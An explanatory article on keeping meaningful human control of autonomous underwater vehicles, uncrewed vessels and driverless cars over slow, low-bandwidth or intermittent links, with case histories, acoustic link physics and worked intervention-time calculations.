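# Meaningful human control of autonomous vehicles and vessels over slow and unreliable links

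## Autonomous vehicles and the people who supervise them

Meaningful human control is the standard that people must have enough real influence over an autonomous system to answer for what it does. This is easiest to picture when the operator has a dependable connection to the machine, but many autonomous vehicles lack one. Their operators reach them by radio, satellite or underwater sound, over links that may be slow, carry very little data, or drop out for hours. Links are worst under water, where radio and light fade within short distances.

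In January 2009 a team from Britain's National Oceanography Centre sent Autosub3, a seven-metre autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV), beneath the floating end of Pine Island Glacier in Antarctica to map the seabed and the underside of the ice. *Autonomous underwater vehicle exploration of the ocean cavity* (Jenkins, Dutrieux and colleagues, 2012) describes the routine. Each run began with five hours in open water, when the team on the icebreaker could follow the vehicle's progress and send an "abort" signal if they saw a problem. Once the vehicle was more than 5 km under the ice, they lost all contact. The ship then left to do other work and returned to an agreed point when the program was due to end.

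*Results of Expert Judgments on the Faults and Risks with Autosub3* (Brito and Griffiths, 2009) reports that the plan for the vehicle's fourth run under the ice was to travel 60 km in, 100 m above the seabed, and turn back on reaching that position or avoiding a collision. The National Oceanography Centre's *The Story of Autosub* describes how, about 55 km in, the vehicle rose into a crevasse in the ice above it and hit the side wall. The planners had not known about the crevasse. Autosub3 had to dive more than 100 m to find a way out, then travelled 55 km back to the ship with a damaged nose, a journey of nine hours at its usual speed of 1.7 metres per second.

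In The Antarctic Sun's *Pine Island cruise* (2009), Adrian Jenkins, who led the British scientists, said that the vehicle had "performed exactly as it was programmed" and blamed the unknown surroundings. Brito and Griffiths list the same event as a failed collision avoidance. Both descriptions can be true, because the vehicle's instructions were inadequate for avoiding ice in that crevasse but good enough to get it home afterwards. A better map would not have removed the problem entirely, because ice moves. Pebody's *Autonomous underwater vehicle collision avoidance for under-ice exploration* (2008) describes how an earlier vehicle, Autosub-2, was returning from a 24-hour Arctic mission in 2004 when it met a deep ridge of ice that had drifted across its route.

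### The machines and where their operators sit

A remotely operated vehicle (ROV) is still connected to its operator by a cable to a ship, where a pilot watches its cameras and steers. The cable carries video almost without delay but limits how far the vehicle can go. In The Engineer's *Robo-sub surveys glacier*, Steve McPhail, who led the Autosub team, described an AUV as having "no connecting wires with the ship and no pilot". Its operators, on a ship or ashore, write the mission beforehand and collect the results afterwards. When Autosub3 is at the surface, its operators can use a radio link to download data and load new instructions without lifting it out of the water. Navies often call AUVs uncrewed underwater vehicles (UUVs), and the largest of them XLUUVs.

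An uncrewed surface vessel is a boat without a crew, often a small one for survey or patrol. Its operator may control it by radio or satellite from a nearby ship or from an office on another continent. For merchant shipping, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations shipping agency, uses a broader term, the maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS). The safety code in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026) defines a MASS as a ship that can "to a varying degree" operate independently of human interaction, so the term includes ships with people aboard. In announcing the code, IMO (2026) described a range from automation on a crewed ship, through remote control, to vessels that make decisions independently. A remote operator works from a remote operations centre, which may run some or all of the ship's functions. According to the U.S.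 Coast Guard (2026), the voluntary code has been in force since 1 July 2026 for cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more. It excludes warships.

A driverless car has the shortest distance to travel to safety and the least time to get there. Its passengers may have no controls, and its supervisors work in a company control room connected to the car through the mobile-phone network. Governments disagree about whether a person must be available to take control. In *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) found that the US Department of Transportation no longer assumed that a car needed human control, while some states still required safety drivers by law.

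### Remote control, supervision and autonomy

Under remote control, a person gives the commands that move the machine. Under supervision, the machine determines its own movements while a person monitors it and intervenes when needed. Autonomy refers to what the machine can determine without a person. The IMO calls equipment or processes "autonomous" when they determine control actions without human intervention "under specified conditions".

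Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles, their mechanical arms and their sensors, with particular attention to human supervision of semi-autonomous systems. Delicate work was still usually done over a cable. In *Display Aids for Remote Control of Untethered Undersea Vehicles*, Verplank observed that submersibles without cables had only followed simple pre-programmed paths or homed in on a target. Verplank proposed keeping a person steering, with the help of a display that drew a prediction over the slow video or sonar picture. In simulations, this gave good control where control was otherwise practically impossible. Such a prediction can make up for a late or slow picture, but it is little help once the picture stops coming.

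Calling a whole vehicle autonomous obscures how much people decide. Firlej and Taeihagh point out that a machine can be autonomous in one function and not in another. For example, a precision-guided munition steers itself towards a target that a person has chosen. Similarly, nobody steered Autosub3 under the glacier, but people had chosen its route, its height above the seabed, what would make it turn and when it had to be back.

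Writers on the subject classify the human role by its place in a "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, the machine needs a person's approval before each relevant action. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A human in command decides whether, when and within what limits to use the machine, but does not decide its individual actions. Military authors often describe this last arrangement from the machine's side and call it "out of the loop".

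The choice between keeping operators in, on or out of the loop depends partly on staffing. Landreth and Pfau, two US Navy submariners, modelled how many underwater vehicles a future attack submarine could run at once. They assumed that one operator could handle a single vehicle in the loop, up to three on the loop and up to 18 out of it. In their model, four crews with eight vehicles scanned 240 miles a day in the loop and 659 on the loop. Out of the loop, two crews could scan the same 659 miles. Landreth and Pfau call the figure of three a first approximation, but the assumed ratios show why a navy with few spare bunks would want its operators to approve fewer of the vehicles' actions.

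Landreth and Pfau would still keep a human in the loop for weapons engagement, but they warn that the constant pilot connection used for armed aerial drones will not work under water. Operators would control vehicles fairly close to the submarine and receive occasional status reports from those farther away. Because weapons engagement needs the closest supervision, it would keep the vehicle nearest to the crewed submarine, which removes much of the reason for sending a vehicle.

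### What each arrangement asks of the link

Suppose an operator on the icebreaker had needed to approve each change of course when Autosub3 entered the crevasse. The vehicle would have had to send a sonar picture good enough to show the wall, and the operator would have had to study it, choose a direction and reply. Autosub3 travels about 100 m in a minute at 1.7 metres per second, and it cannot hover while it waits because it steers with a rudder and fins. A reply that took a minute would therefore have come too late. Human approval of each action requires a link that is fast, can carry a detailed picture and is available whenever a decision has to be made.

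A human on the loop needs less communication, perhaps only brief reports of position, depth and any faults, and a single signal to stop the vehicle. The engineers had roughly this arrangement for the first five hours of each run, while the ship could still call the vehicle back. They had good reason to watch closely then, since in the more optimistic of Brito and Griffiths's two models, the vehicle's chance of surviving under an ice shelf fell by about 0.1 over the first 30 km and by only 0.02 over the next 70.

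A person on the loop must not lose the link, because they would also lose the power to stop the machine. Stopping must also be safe. In open water, an aborted mission ends at the surface, where a ship can pick the vehicle up. Under an ice shelf, the vehicle cannot surface, so being able to stop it is of little use. McPhail, Furlong and colleagues (2009), in *Exploring beneath the PIG Ice Shelf with the Autosub3 AUV*, write that any significant technical failure would have meant total loss, with no hope of recovering the vehicle from 60 km inside the cavity.

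A person can command a vehicle without any link to it after departure, but must know a great deal beforehand. For Autosub3, the person in command was the director of the oceanography centre, who set the acceptable probability of losing the vehicle at 10 per cent for the smallest set of missions and 20 per cent for the larger set that the scientists wanted if the sea was free of ice. The first estimates were far higher, at 26 to 56 per cent and 53 to 86 per cent respectively. The engineers then redesigned a faulty actuator and added a distance over which they would monitor the vehicle before sending it under the ice. After the collision, three of the centre's own experts put the probability that such a fault would destroy the vehicle at 0.58. With that figure included, the model gave a combined risk of loss of 9 per cent for two further missions. The director authorised them, and both succeeded.

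This is a serious kind of decision, and a person made it knowing the odds. But it concerned missions and probabilities, not any particular turn the vehicle would make. It also relied on what people knew at the time. The planners had assumed a fairly flat seabed, but the vehicle found a ridge about 300 m high.

### Latency, bandwidth and intermittency

For a supervisor, a "bad connection" can mean any of three defects, and a link can have one without the others.

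Latency is the delay between sending a message and its arrival. It is why a television reporter on a satellite line stands silent for a moment after each question. Round-trip latency includes the return journey, and is the delay that matters to an operator who has to see something and then respond to it. The bandwidth of a data link is the amount of data it carries per second, measured in bits. On a weak hotel connection, a text message goes through while a video call freezes, because video needs more bandwidth than the connection has. A parcel of hard disks in the post carries an enormous amount of data but takes days to arrive.

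An intermittent link works only some of the time, either because of circumstances, as when a phone call drops in a train tunnel, or by choice, as when someone puts a phone in flight mode. Naval vehicles have a reason to stay silent, since an enemy may pick up an acoustic signal.

Latency, low bandwidth and intermittency impair supervision in different ways. With latency, the supervisor sees an out-of-date picture, and the situation may have changed further by the time a reply reaches the vehicle. With low bandwidth, the picture is current but crude. The supervisor might receive a depth and a heading, but not the sonar image that would have shown a wall. When the link drops out, the supervisor receives nothing and can't tell whether the vehicle is safe. The icebreaker heard nothing from Autosub3 both when it was working normally and when it was stuck in the crevasse. An unsupervised interval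 is a period in which no command can reach the vehicle. Autosub3 spent 94 hours under the ice over six missions, an average of nearly 16 hours each, and was out of contact for most of that time. The IMO's code for surface ships also treats these problems separately, including bandwidth and latency among its requirements for a ship's connection and calling for measures to deal with disconnection.

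### Control of a machine out of reach

The phrase "meaningful human control" arose in the debate on autonomous weapons, out of fear that people would lose control over life-and-death decisions. It has since spread to cars, ships and other civil machines. Not all governments accept the wording. A 2012 US Department of Defense directive instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and Firlej and Taeihagh explain that US officials found "control" too restrictive because it could imply constant human input.

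A vehicle under an ice shelf cannot receive constant input. In January 2024 the University of Gothenburg lost its AUV, Ran, beneath Thwaites Glacier in Antarctica. The university's *Underwater vehicle gone missing under a glacier* explains that the team had programmed the route in advance and built up from easier dives to harder ones. Ran did not appear at the rendezvous point, and searches with acoustic equipment, helicopters and drones found nothing. "All we know is that something unexpected happened under the ice," said Anna Wåhlin, who led the project. According to the university's *Replacement for lost AUV Ran is on its way*, a successor is due this winter, with better navigation and "more robust decision support for emergencies".

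The British team behind Autosub3 and the Swedish team behind Ran had prepared in much the same way, but only Autosub3 came back. That difference is a poor test of control, because neither team could have sent a command at the moment when it mattered. Firlej and Taeihagh's distinction between direct and indirect control is more useful. Direct control concerns how far the machine depends on a person, for instance whether an operator can override it, while indirect control concerns how far people can trust the machine's performance. Both teams had given up direct control once their vehicles were deep under the ice, and both had worked hard at indirect control. The owner of a research vehicle can leave open whether a person can control a machine they cannot reach, since the owner bears the loss. The question is harder to leave open when the vehicle carries a weapon or shares the water with other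 people's ships.

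## How much a link can carry, and how late

Autosub3 and Ran were out of contact because sea water blocks almost every signal that engineers use in air. Dissolved salt makes sea water conduct electricity, so a radio wave drives small currents in it and loses its energy as heat. Hydro International's *Underwater Communications and the Level of Autonomy of AUVs* gives the range of an ordinary Wi-Fi signal in sea water as about 10 cm.

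Lower radio frequencies travel further through water, though not by much. The skin depth is the distance over which a wave shrinks to 37 per cent of its original strength. In metres, it is roughly 500 divided by the square root of the product of the water's conductivity and the wave's frequency. At a typical conductivity of 4 siemens per metre, the skin depth is 25 cm at 1 megahertz and 2.5 m at 10 kilohertz (kHz), so a hundredfold cut in frequency increases the reach only tenfold. *Underwater acoustic communications* (Li, Chitre and Stojanovic, 2025) likewise gives radio a range of a few metres at about 10 kHz. It gives blue-green light a limit of about 100 m, depending on how clear the water is.

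Sound is a pressure wave, and it can travel tens or even hundreds of kilometres through water because water is hard to compress. A wireless link to a submerged vehicle more than about 100 m away therefore nearly always uses acoustic modems, which turn data into sound and back.

### Delay and transmission time

Sound travels through sea water at about 1,500 metres per second, some 200,000 times slower than radio travels through air. Two simple formulas determine how long a message takes:

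delay = distance ÷ 1,500 metres per second

transmission time = number of bits ÷ data rate

The time a message takes to arrive in full is the propagation delay plus the transmission time. Suppose a vehicle is 10 km from its operator and the link carries 1 kilobit per second. The propagation delay is 6.7 seconds each way, so a round trip takes about 13 seconds, not counting the time people spend thinking. A 64-bit command to stop adds less than a tenth of a second of transmission time. But a one-megabyte sonar image is 8 million bits and takes 8,000 seconds to transmit, or 2 hours and 13 minutes. In that time Autosub3, at its usual speed, would travel 13.6 km, which is more than the length of the link.

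At this distance and data rate, a message of about 6,700 bits, or some 830 characters of plain text, takes as long to transmit as the sound takes to travel. A faster modem hardly helps with shorter messages, because most of the wait is for the sound to arrive. For much longer messages, moving the operator closer helps only if the shorter distance also allows a higher data rate.

A surface ship can send the same image in only 0.8 seconds over a satellite link that carries 10 megabits per second. A satellite in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 km up, adds a delay of about a quarter of a second, and one in low orbit adds far less. According to Marine Link's *ACUA Ocean USV Collects 100 Hours of Continuous Multi-Domain Data* (2026), such connections let operators in Plymouth monitor and control the uncrewed surface vessel PIONEER while it spent more than 100 hours at sea in June 2026, 16 to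 20 nautical miles offshore. The operators received its seabed survey data in real time, and a separate team near Cheltenham ran its radio surveillance equipment.

### Why longer links carry less

Sound weakens with distance because it spreads out and because the water absorbs part of it as heat. *Joint Optimization of Cooperation Efficiency and Communication Covertness for Target Detection* (2025) gives the total loss over a distance d as d^χ × a(f)^d. The exponent χ describes the spreading and usually lies between 1 and 2, while a(f) is the absorption per kilometre at frequency f. Each extra kilometre therefore multiplies the absorption loss by a(f).

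Engineers often estimate absorption with Thorp's formula, an empirical fit. With the frequency in kilohertz, it gives the loss in decibels per kilometre:

0.11f² ÷ (1 + f²) + 44f² ÷ (4,100 + f²) + 0.000275f² + 0.003

A loss of 10 decibels leaves a tenth of the power, and 20 decibels leaves a hundredth. The formula gives an absorption of about 0.07 decibels per kilometre at 1 kHz, 1.2 at 10 kHz and 34 at 100 kHz. Over 10 km, absorption alone leaves 85 per cent of the power at 1 kHz and about 6.5 per cent at 10 kHz. At 100 kHz the loss is 340 decibels, and no receiver could detect what remains.

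A long-range modem has to use low frequencies, where only a narrow band is available. Noise limits how low it can go, because the sea's background noise is strongest at around 1 kHz and fades at higher frequencies. Each distance therefore has a best frequency, with a usable band around it. Li, Chitre and Stojanovic calculate that this band is about 10 kHz wide for a 10 km link and only about 1 kHz wide for a 100 km link. All else being equal, the 100 km link would carry about a tenth as much data.

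Relays can recover the lost capacity. Ten hops of 10 km each would give a 100 km route the wider band of a short link, but they would not deliver a message sooner. Sound would still take 67 seconds to travel the route, and each relay would add a delay because most underwater modems cannot receive while they transmit.

*Underwater Acoustic Channel Library* (Li, Chitre and colleagues, 2026) provides recordings of test signals from eight places. At one extreme, over 14 km off Japan, the signal ran at 4,000 symbols per second (a symbol is one unit of the signal and carries a bit or two). At the other, over 3,250 km of the Pacific between San Diego and Hawaii, a 75-hertz signal ran at 37.5 symbols per second. Travelling at 1,500 metres per second, the sound took about 36 minutes to arrive.

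### Echoes, noise and motion

Like distance, echoes limit the data rate. Sound bounces off the surface and the seabed, so the receiver picks up each symbol several times. In one recording from the library, made off Rhode Island over a few kilometres, the strong echoes lasted about 7 milliseconds and the weak ones about 17. The transmitter was sending a new symbol every 0.2 milliseconds, so the strong echoes of each symbol overlapped the next 35 symbols.

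An acoustic modem can wait for the echoes to die away before it sends the next symbol, which is robust but slow. It can send much faster by transmitting continuously while the receiver estimates the pattern of echoes and subtracts them. But the pattern changes constantly as the vehicle and the water's surface move, so each estimate goes out of date, typically after about 100 milliseconds according to Li, Chitre and Stojanovic.

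The vehicle's motion stretches or squeezes the signal, much as a siren changes pitch when it passes. This Doppler effect depends on the ratio of the vehicle's speed to the speed of the wave. For a vehicle moving at 1.5 metres per second and communicating by sound underwater, the ratio is one in a thousand, roughly 100,000 times larger than for a radio moving at the same speed.

Echoes interfere less with vertical links. In October 2024, Japanese researchers sent a test signal from 8.7 km down in the Mariana Trench to a ship above at 12,500 symbols per second, faster than the 9,600 used in Singapore over no more than 400 m of shallow water beside a busy shipping channel. A ship directly above its vehicle may have a better connection than a much nearer ship off to the side.

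Noise also varies from place to place. Snapping shrimp crackle in warm seas, ice cracks in polar ones, and ships add noise anywhere. Changes in temperature and depth bend sound away from some areas, leaving "shadow zones" where a vehicle receives little sound even well within range. Li, Chitre and Stojanovic write that tides, bubbles, passing ships and rough weather can cut a link for tens of minutes, "if not hours". These outages matter more to a supervisor than the average data rate, because one can begin just when a command is needed.

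These effects help explain why published speeds vary widely. *State-of-the-Art Underwater Vehicles and Technologies Enabling Smart Ocean* (2024) lists about 10 kilobits per second for all distances from 5 to 100 km. Li, Chitre and Stojanovic suggest a few kilobits per second over 10 km, and Hydro International a few hundred bits per second over tens of kilometres. The modems in *Is DRL-based MAC Ready for Underwater Acoustic Networks?* (2026), which combined simulations with a field experiment, ran at 100 bits per second and needed about five seconds between transmissions. The higher figures show what a good link can do in good conditions, so someone deciding whether a stop command will get through should plan around the lower ones. The 1 kilobit per second in the example above is a moderate assumption.

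### JANUS, a shared language

Underwater modems from different makers often cannot communicate with each other. In 2017 NATO adopted JANUS, the first international standard for underwater digital communication, as a common starting point. IEEE Spectrum's *Underwater Robots Learn a New Language, JANUS* describes how devices signal their presence at around 11.5 kHz and can then switch to a faster method that both support.

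The basic JANUS message contains 64 bits. Li and Zheng's *Experimental Evaluation of JANUS Fast Modes in Very High Acoustic Frequency Bands* explains that the modem hops between 13 pairs of tones and adds extra bits so that the receiver can correct errors. These measures make the link more robust but limit the data rate to 80 bits per second. A basic message lasts about 1.1 seconds, including its fixed opening signal. At 80 bits per second, the one-megabyte image would take nearly 28 hours.

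Li and Zheng tested a faster version of JANUS in two lakes and at a coastal site. They kept the JANUS greeting but moved it to around 115 kHz and attached data at up to 34.5 kilobits per second. This worked well in easier conditions, but where echoes arrived close together, the original receiver software made many errors. Their improved software recovered about 30 per cent of the faulty messages. By Thorp's formula, absorption at 115 kHz is about 37 decibels per kilometre, so the faster version is for vehicles that are already near each other.

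A 64-bit message can hold a stop command or a short status report, so JANUS could support a person on the loop within its range. dcdata.co.za's *The Internet of Underwater Things* gives that range as up to 10 km in normal use and 28 km in tests. The standard does not carry a message through a chain of relays. *Towards a Connected Heterogeneous All-Medium Integrated Network (CHAIN) for Converged Connectivity* (2026) says that JANUS covers first contact and coordination but not a full network.

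### Faster links and their limits

Underwater, light can carry far more data than sound, with almost no delay. *Robust and Active Visible-Light Integrated Photonics on Thin-Film Lithium Tantalate* (2026) reports 64 gigabits per second over 9 m of clear tap water, achieved by bouncing the beam between mirrors in a 1 m laboratory tank. *Offset Pointing for Energy-efficient Reception in Underwater Optical Wireless Communication* (2026) cites earlier experiments that reached 2.5 gigabits per second over 60 m and 500 megabits per second over 100 m. At sea, Kalyan and Chitre, in *Concept Of Operations for Collaborative Human Robot Inspection and Intervention System*, expect optical modems to work over 20 to 50 m in clear water and to deteriorate quickly in murky water. Bubbles, a badly aimed beam or a passing shoal of fish can also interrupt the light, as *Second-Order Fade Statistics in Underwater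 Optical Wireless Communications* (2026) explains.

A fibre-optic cable, like the tether of an ROV, avoids these limits but can snag or break. As a compromise for inspecting offshore structures, Kalyan and Chitre propose a base station on the seabed, connected by cable to a buoy with a radio link to shore. The vehicle has no tether but stays close enough to the base station for a fast wireless connection. They aim to send 100 kilobits per second by sound over about 100 m, which would be enough for video if the vehicle sent only what had changed.

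Buoys and relay vessels help because they keep the slow, acoustic part of the route short. A vehicle 100 m below a buoy has an acoustic delay of 0.07 seconds, even if its operator is on another continent. Without the buoy, the operator could not reach it. But the buoy or relay vessel has to stay near the vehicle, and neither can float above a vehicle that is under an ice shelf.

Navies also use very low frequency radio, at 3 to 30 kHz, to reach submerged submarines. The waves travel thousands of kilometres through air and penetrate roughly 10 to 20 m of seawater. The transmitting aerials on shore are too large for a submarine to carry, so it can receive messages this way but cannot reply. An operator could use the same method to order an uncrewed vehicle near the surface to return, but would receive no information over this link about what the vehicle was doing.

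The table compares these links. The acoustic and optical ranges and rates come from the works above, the delays are calculated from distance and wave speed, and the figures for radio, cable and satellite are typical values.

| Link | Range | Data rate | One-way delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acoustic modem, short range | Up to 1 km | Up to 100 kbit/s | Up to 0.7 s | Echoes, especially in shallow water |
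| Acoustic modem, long range | 10–100 km | About 100 bit/s to 10 kbit/s | 7–67 s | Too slow for images; long outages |
| JANUS, basic message | Up to about 10 km; 28 km in tests | 80 bit/s | Up to 7 s at 10 km | Very short messages |
| Optical modem | 20–50 m; about 100 m at best | Megabits to gigabits per second | Under a millionth of a second | Murky water and poor aim |
| Very low frequency radio | Thousands of km, but only the top 10–20 m of sea | Up to a few hundred bit/s | Hundredths of a second | One-way only |
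| Fibre-optic cable | Length of the cable | Gigabits per second | 0.05 ms per 10 km | Snags, breaks and limits movement |
| Buoy or relay vessel | Acoustic range below, radio range above | That of the slower leg | 0.07 s per 100 m of water, plus the radio leg | Must stay near the vehicle |
| Satellite, from the surface | Nearly worldwide | Often megabits per second | Hundredths of a second to 0.25 s | Does not work under water; outages and jamming |

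### Silence and jamming

The sea limits communication, but a naval vehicle may also stay silent to avoid detection. In August 2026, Naval Today's *Ultra Maritime tests autonomous technology for counter-UUV and ASW* reported trials of equipment meant for use against uncrewed underwater vehicles as well as submarines.

A silent vehicle could still receive an order to stop, because listening makes no noise. But its operator would get no confirmation and no report on which to base the order. Sending the order also gives away the sender's position, which matters less for a distant buoy than for a crewed submarine. *Joint Optimization of Cooperation Efficiency and Communication Covertness for Target Detection* treats concealment as a matter of degree, to be weighed against how well a group of AUVs can work together. Li, Chitre and Stojanovic describe focusing the sound in one direction as a way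 to keep it from unintended listeners, though they call the method an open frontier.

Coming up to use a satellite can give away an underwater vessel's position, since others can see its mast above the water and trace its radio signal. PIONEER's surveillance payload in June 2026 was a direction finder, which traces radio signals.

An opponent can also break the link by making noise at the right frequencies, especially from closer to the vehicle than the operator is. If an operator 10 km from a vehicle and a jammer 1 km from it transmit with equal power at 10 kHz, the jammer's sound is about 370 times as intense as the operator's when it reaches the vehicle, assuming Thorp's formula for absorption and a spreading exponent of 1.5. Hopping between tones gives some protection, but JANUS is an open standard, so an opponent knows which tones to expect. The vehicle may also be unable to distinguish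 jamming from the effects of a noisy ship or a shadow zone.

Surface vessels are vulnerable in a different way, because many depend on one satellite company. Jeans (2026) reported in *Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon's growing reliance on SpaceX* that a worldwide Starlink failure in August 2025 left two dozen of the US Navy's uncrewed boats drifting off California for almost an hour, although nobody had attacked them. A link with ample capacity for one vessel can also be too small for a fleet. Four months before the outage, Starlink had performed poorly when operators tried to control many boats and aerial drones at once, according to a Navy safety report quoted by Marine Link.

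The company that provides a link can also decide how its customers use it, so a navy that wants to be able to recall its boats has to consider its supplier as well as its enemy. In October 2026, Altman (2026), in *Major Ukrainian Arms Maker Rethinking Future Reliance On Starlink*, described the effect of a speed limit for weapons using Starlink and found that every alternative to it had large drawbacks. Later that month, Tucker (2026), in *The US space industry will suffer for Ukraine's Starlink outage, experts say*, reported complaints from American allies.

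### What recent trials have changed

The trials of 2025 and 2026 mostly improved how links are arranged, and less so the links themselves. In June 2026, in Plymouth Sound, PIONEER tracked and controlled an AUV from the surface. Two AUVs also navigated at the same time using only a set of acoustic beacons on the seabed, which can send position updates up to 600 m (Laursen, *Comms and Control*, 2026). Visitors to a control room ashore watched the vehicles' tracks and data live (Marine Technology News, *UK Subsea Trials Site Completes First Major Test*, 2026). A person on land could follow a submerged vehicle with little delay, as long as a surface vessel stayed nearby.

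A month later, off Hawaii, the defence company L3Harris tested an acoustic relay called Rock Lobster with the US Navy and an Australian uncrewed surface vessel. In its own account, *L3Harris' "Rock Lobster" Acoustic Communications System Advances AUKUS Undersea Warfare Capabilities* (Seapower Magazine, 2026), the company presents the test as proof that allied equipment can work together, but gives no figures for range, data rate or lost messages.

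There is also some evidence of better reliability. The modem maker Subnero reports in Marine Technology News (*Subnero Acoustic Modems Supported in OceanScan MST's LAUV*, 2026) that researchers in Singapore have commanded an AUV by sound for more than a year, in water full of shrimp noise, strong currents and bubbles from ships. The claim comes from the seller, but a year in such water is a harder test than a demonstration of a few days.

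Other work aims to keep vehicles where acoustic signals can reach them. Warsight's *SEA's acoustic comms prediction software makes AUKUS Maritime Big Play debut* (2026) describes software that predicts how well sound will carry and suggests changes, such as a different depth. Its British developer, SEA, planned to try it with AUVs off San Diego in October 2026. NATO has finished designing a network to link crewed and uncrewed craft under water. Warsight's *AUWB-MN* (2026) reports that a demonstration in the far north will follow in July 2027.

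A project at Florida Atlantic University uses sound to send commands and light to send large amounts of data. Its leader, George Sklivanitis, told Laursen that present systems force operators "to choose between range and speed". With both sound and light, a vehicle can use whichever suits the moment, but it still has to come within range of the light to send an image quickly.

No modem can make sound travel faster or stop sea water absorbing high frequencies, and vehicles are going further. Laursen reports that Envoy, an AUV with a hydrogen fuel cell, has travelled more than 2,000 km in 385 hours without surfacing. Sound would take 22 minutes to cross that distance. Only a low-frequency signal would get that far, and it could carry very little data. Unless a relay travels with the vehicle or the vehicle surfaces, its operators have to rely on the instructions they gave it before it left.

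## When a supervisor can still intervene in time

An operator who can reach a vehicle may still reach it too late. The intervention time runs from an event near the vehicle to the moment the operator's response takes effect there. It has five parts:

intervention time = detection + report + judgement + command + response

Intervention works only if all its steps together take less time than is left before harm. The vehicle's sensors and software have to detect the event, and the report has to reach the operator, who has to understand it and decide what to do. The command then has to travel back, and the vehicle needs time to respond, because a heavy hull does not stop or turn at once. For a collision, the time left is roughly the distance to the other object divided by the closing speed.

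Some of the delay is easy to overlook. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026), by the Maniformer robotics team, advises builders of remote-controlled robots to measure delay across the whole loop, because a smoothing filter that runs in less than a millisecond can make the robot's motion lag by more than 200 milliseconds. *Compressed Underwater Acoustic Communications for Dynamic Interaction with Underwater Vehicles* (2019) counts both the time modems take to operate and the travel time of sound as obstacles to urgent commands under water.

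### An example at 10 km

Suppose a vehicle detects an unknown object 10 km from its operator and sends a 10-kilobyte report, enough for a small, heavily compressed sonar image, at 1 kilobit per second. The report contains 80,000 bits, so it takes 80 seconds to transmit, and the acoustic signal takes another 6.7 seconds to reach the operator. The operator thinks for 30 seconds and sends a 64-bit command, which arrives 6.7 seconds later. The total is about 123 seconds, not counting the time the vehicle takes to detect the object and respond to the command.

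A torpedo at 50 knots covers 3.2 km in that time. If the unknown object is a torpedo heading for the vehicle from less than 3.2 km away, an order to turn away will arrive too late. Autosub3 would cover only 210 m in the same two minutes. A supervisor could therefore use the same link to steer a survey vehicle around a rock detected half a kilometre ahead, but not to turn a vehicle away from a nearby torpedo in time.

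The table changes one quantity at a time and keeps the rest of the example as it was.

| Change to the example | Intervention time | Distance covered at 50 knots |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 min 3 s | 3.2 km |
| Operator 1 km away | 1 min 51 s | 2.9 km |
| Operator 100 km away, same data rate | 4 min 3 s | 6.3 km |
| Link carries 10 kilobits per second | 51 s | 1.3 km |
| Link carries 100 bits per second | 14 min 4 s | 21.7 km |
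| Report of only 64 bits | 43 s | 1.1 km |
| 5 seconds of thought | 1 min 38 s | 2.5 km |
| 5 minutes of thought | 6 min 33 s | 10.1 km |

In the original example, the data rate has the largest effect on the total time. Transmitting the report takes 65 per cent of that time, the operator's thinking takes 24 per cent and the sound's travel takes 11 per cent. Moving the operator 9 km closer would save only 12 seconds, while a link ten times faster would save 72 seconds. At 100 km the link would probably also be slower, and at 100 bits per second the total time would be about 16 minutes.

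Cutting the report to 64 bits saves 80 seconds with the same modem, and the operator's thinking time then becomes the largest part of the delay. Even if the report were almost zero length and the operator decided instantly, sound would still take 13 seconds to make the round trip, and the torpedo covers about 340 m in that time.

Shortening the vehicle's reports is the easiest way to gain time. *Compressed Underwater Acoustic Communications* describes a method that uses a filter to estimate the vehicle's track, so the vehicle has to report only when it changes course. This works well for positions, which the operator's computer can predict. It helps much less with an unknown object, because the operator needs the detail to judge what the object is.

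### Why delay makes steering unstable

Suppose a vehicle drifts to the right of its route and the operator steers left. Because the picture is delayed, the operator still sees the old error after the vehicle has returned to the route, and keeps steering left. By the time the picture shows the vehicle on its route, the vehicle is well to the left of it, and the operator makes the same mistake in the other direction. If each swing is wider than the last, the operator loses control.

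A simple model shows how much steering a given delay allows. Let x be the distance from the route, and let the operator correct it at a rate k times the error in the delayed picture:

dx/dt = −k × x(t − τ)

Here τ is the round-trip delay. The swings die out only if k × τ is less than π/2 (about 1.57). The vehicle returns to its route without overshooting only if k × τ is at most 1/e (about 0.37). If the delay doubles, the steering must therefore be half as strong to stay within the same limit.

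With the example's 13.3-second round trip, an operator who wants no overshoot can remove at most one thirty-sixth of the visible error each second, and Autosub3 travels about 60 m in 36 seconds. Such gentle steering might keep a vehicle on a survey line in open water, but it would be far too slow in a crevasse. The model also assumes a continuous picture, which a link of 1 kilobit per second cannot provide.

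On a road, remote driving can fail at much shorter delays. Khalil and Kwon (2026), in *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency*, ran 180 simulated drives, 30 at each of six delay settings. A fixed program steered from a delayed camera picture and aimed for 30 km/h. It completed every route when the picture was 150 milliseconds late, but fewer than half at 225 milliseconds. Adding a delay to the steering commands made it fail sooner. The program never changed its behaviour, so the delay alone explains the failures, though a person might have done better by slowing down.

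Slowing down does not fully protect remote drivers from the effects of delay. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 10 volunteers to drive a simulated robot with a joystick at delays from 0 to 500 milliseconds, in steps of 100. As the delay grew, the volunteers drove more slowly but still strayed further from the route. The first significant loss of both speed and accuracy came between 200 and 300 milliseconds. Leaving aside differences between people, delay accounted for 67 per cent of the variation in speed and 81 per cent of the variation in accuracy (η² of 0.67 and 0.81).

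Chen and colleagues also recorded the volunteers' brain activity, which changed at delays of 100 to 200 milliseconds and levelled off at about 400. They suggest 400 milliseconds as a maximum delay for safe operation. That seems too high, because they interpret the levelling off as a sign that people had no more effort to give, and the driving had already deteriorated at 300. Ten young volunteers is also a small sample for setting a limit. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* recommends keeping the delay below about 100 milliseconds.

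When the operator is 225 m away, sound takes 300 milliseconds to make the round trip through sea water, not counting other delays. Continuous steering by acoustic link is therefore practical only at short range at best, whatever modem is used.

Remote drivers can handle a steady delay more easily than a changing one, according to earlier work cited in *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026). An operator can learn to allow for a constant lag, but not for one that differs with every command. An acoustic link that resends lost messages produces this kind of changing delay.

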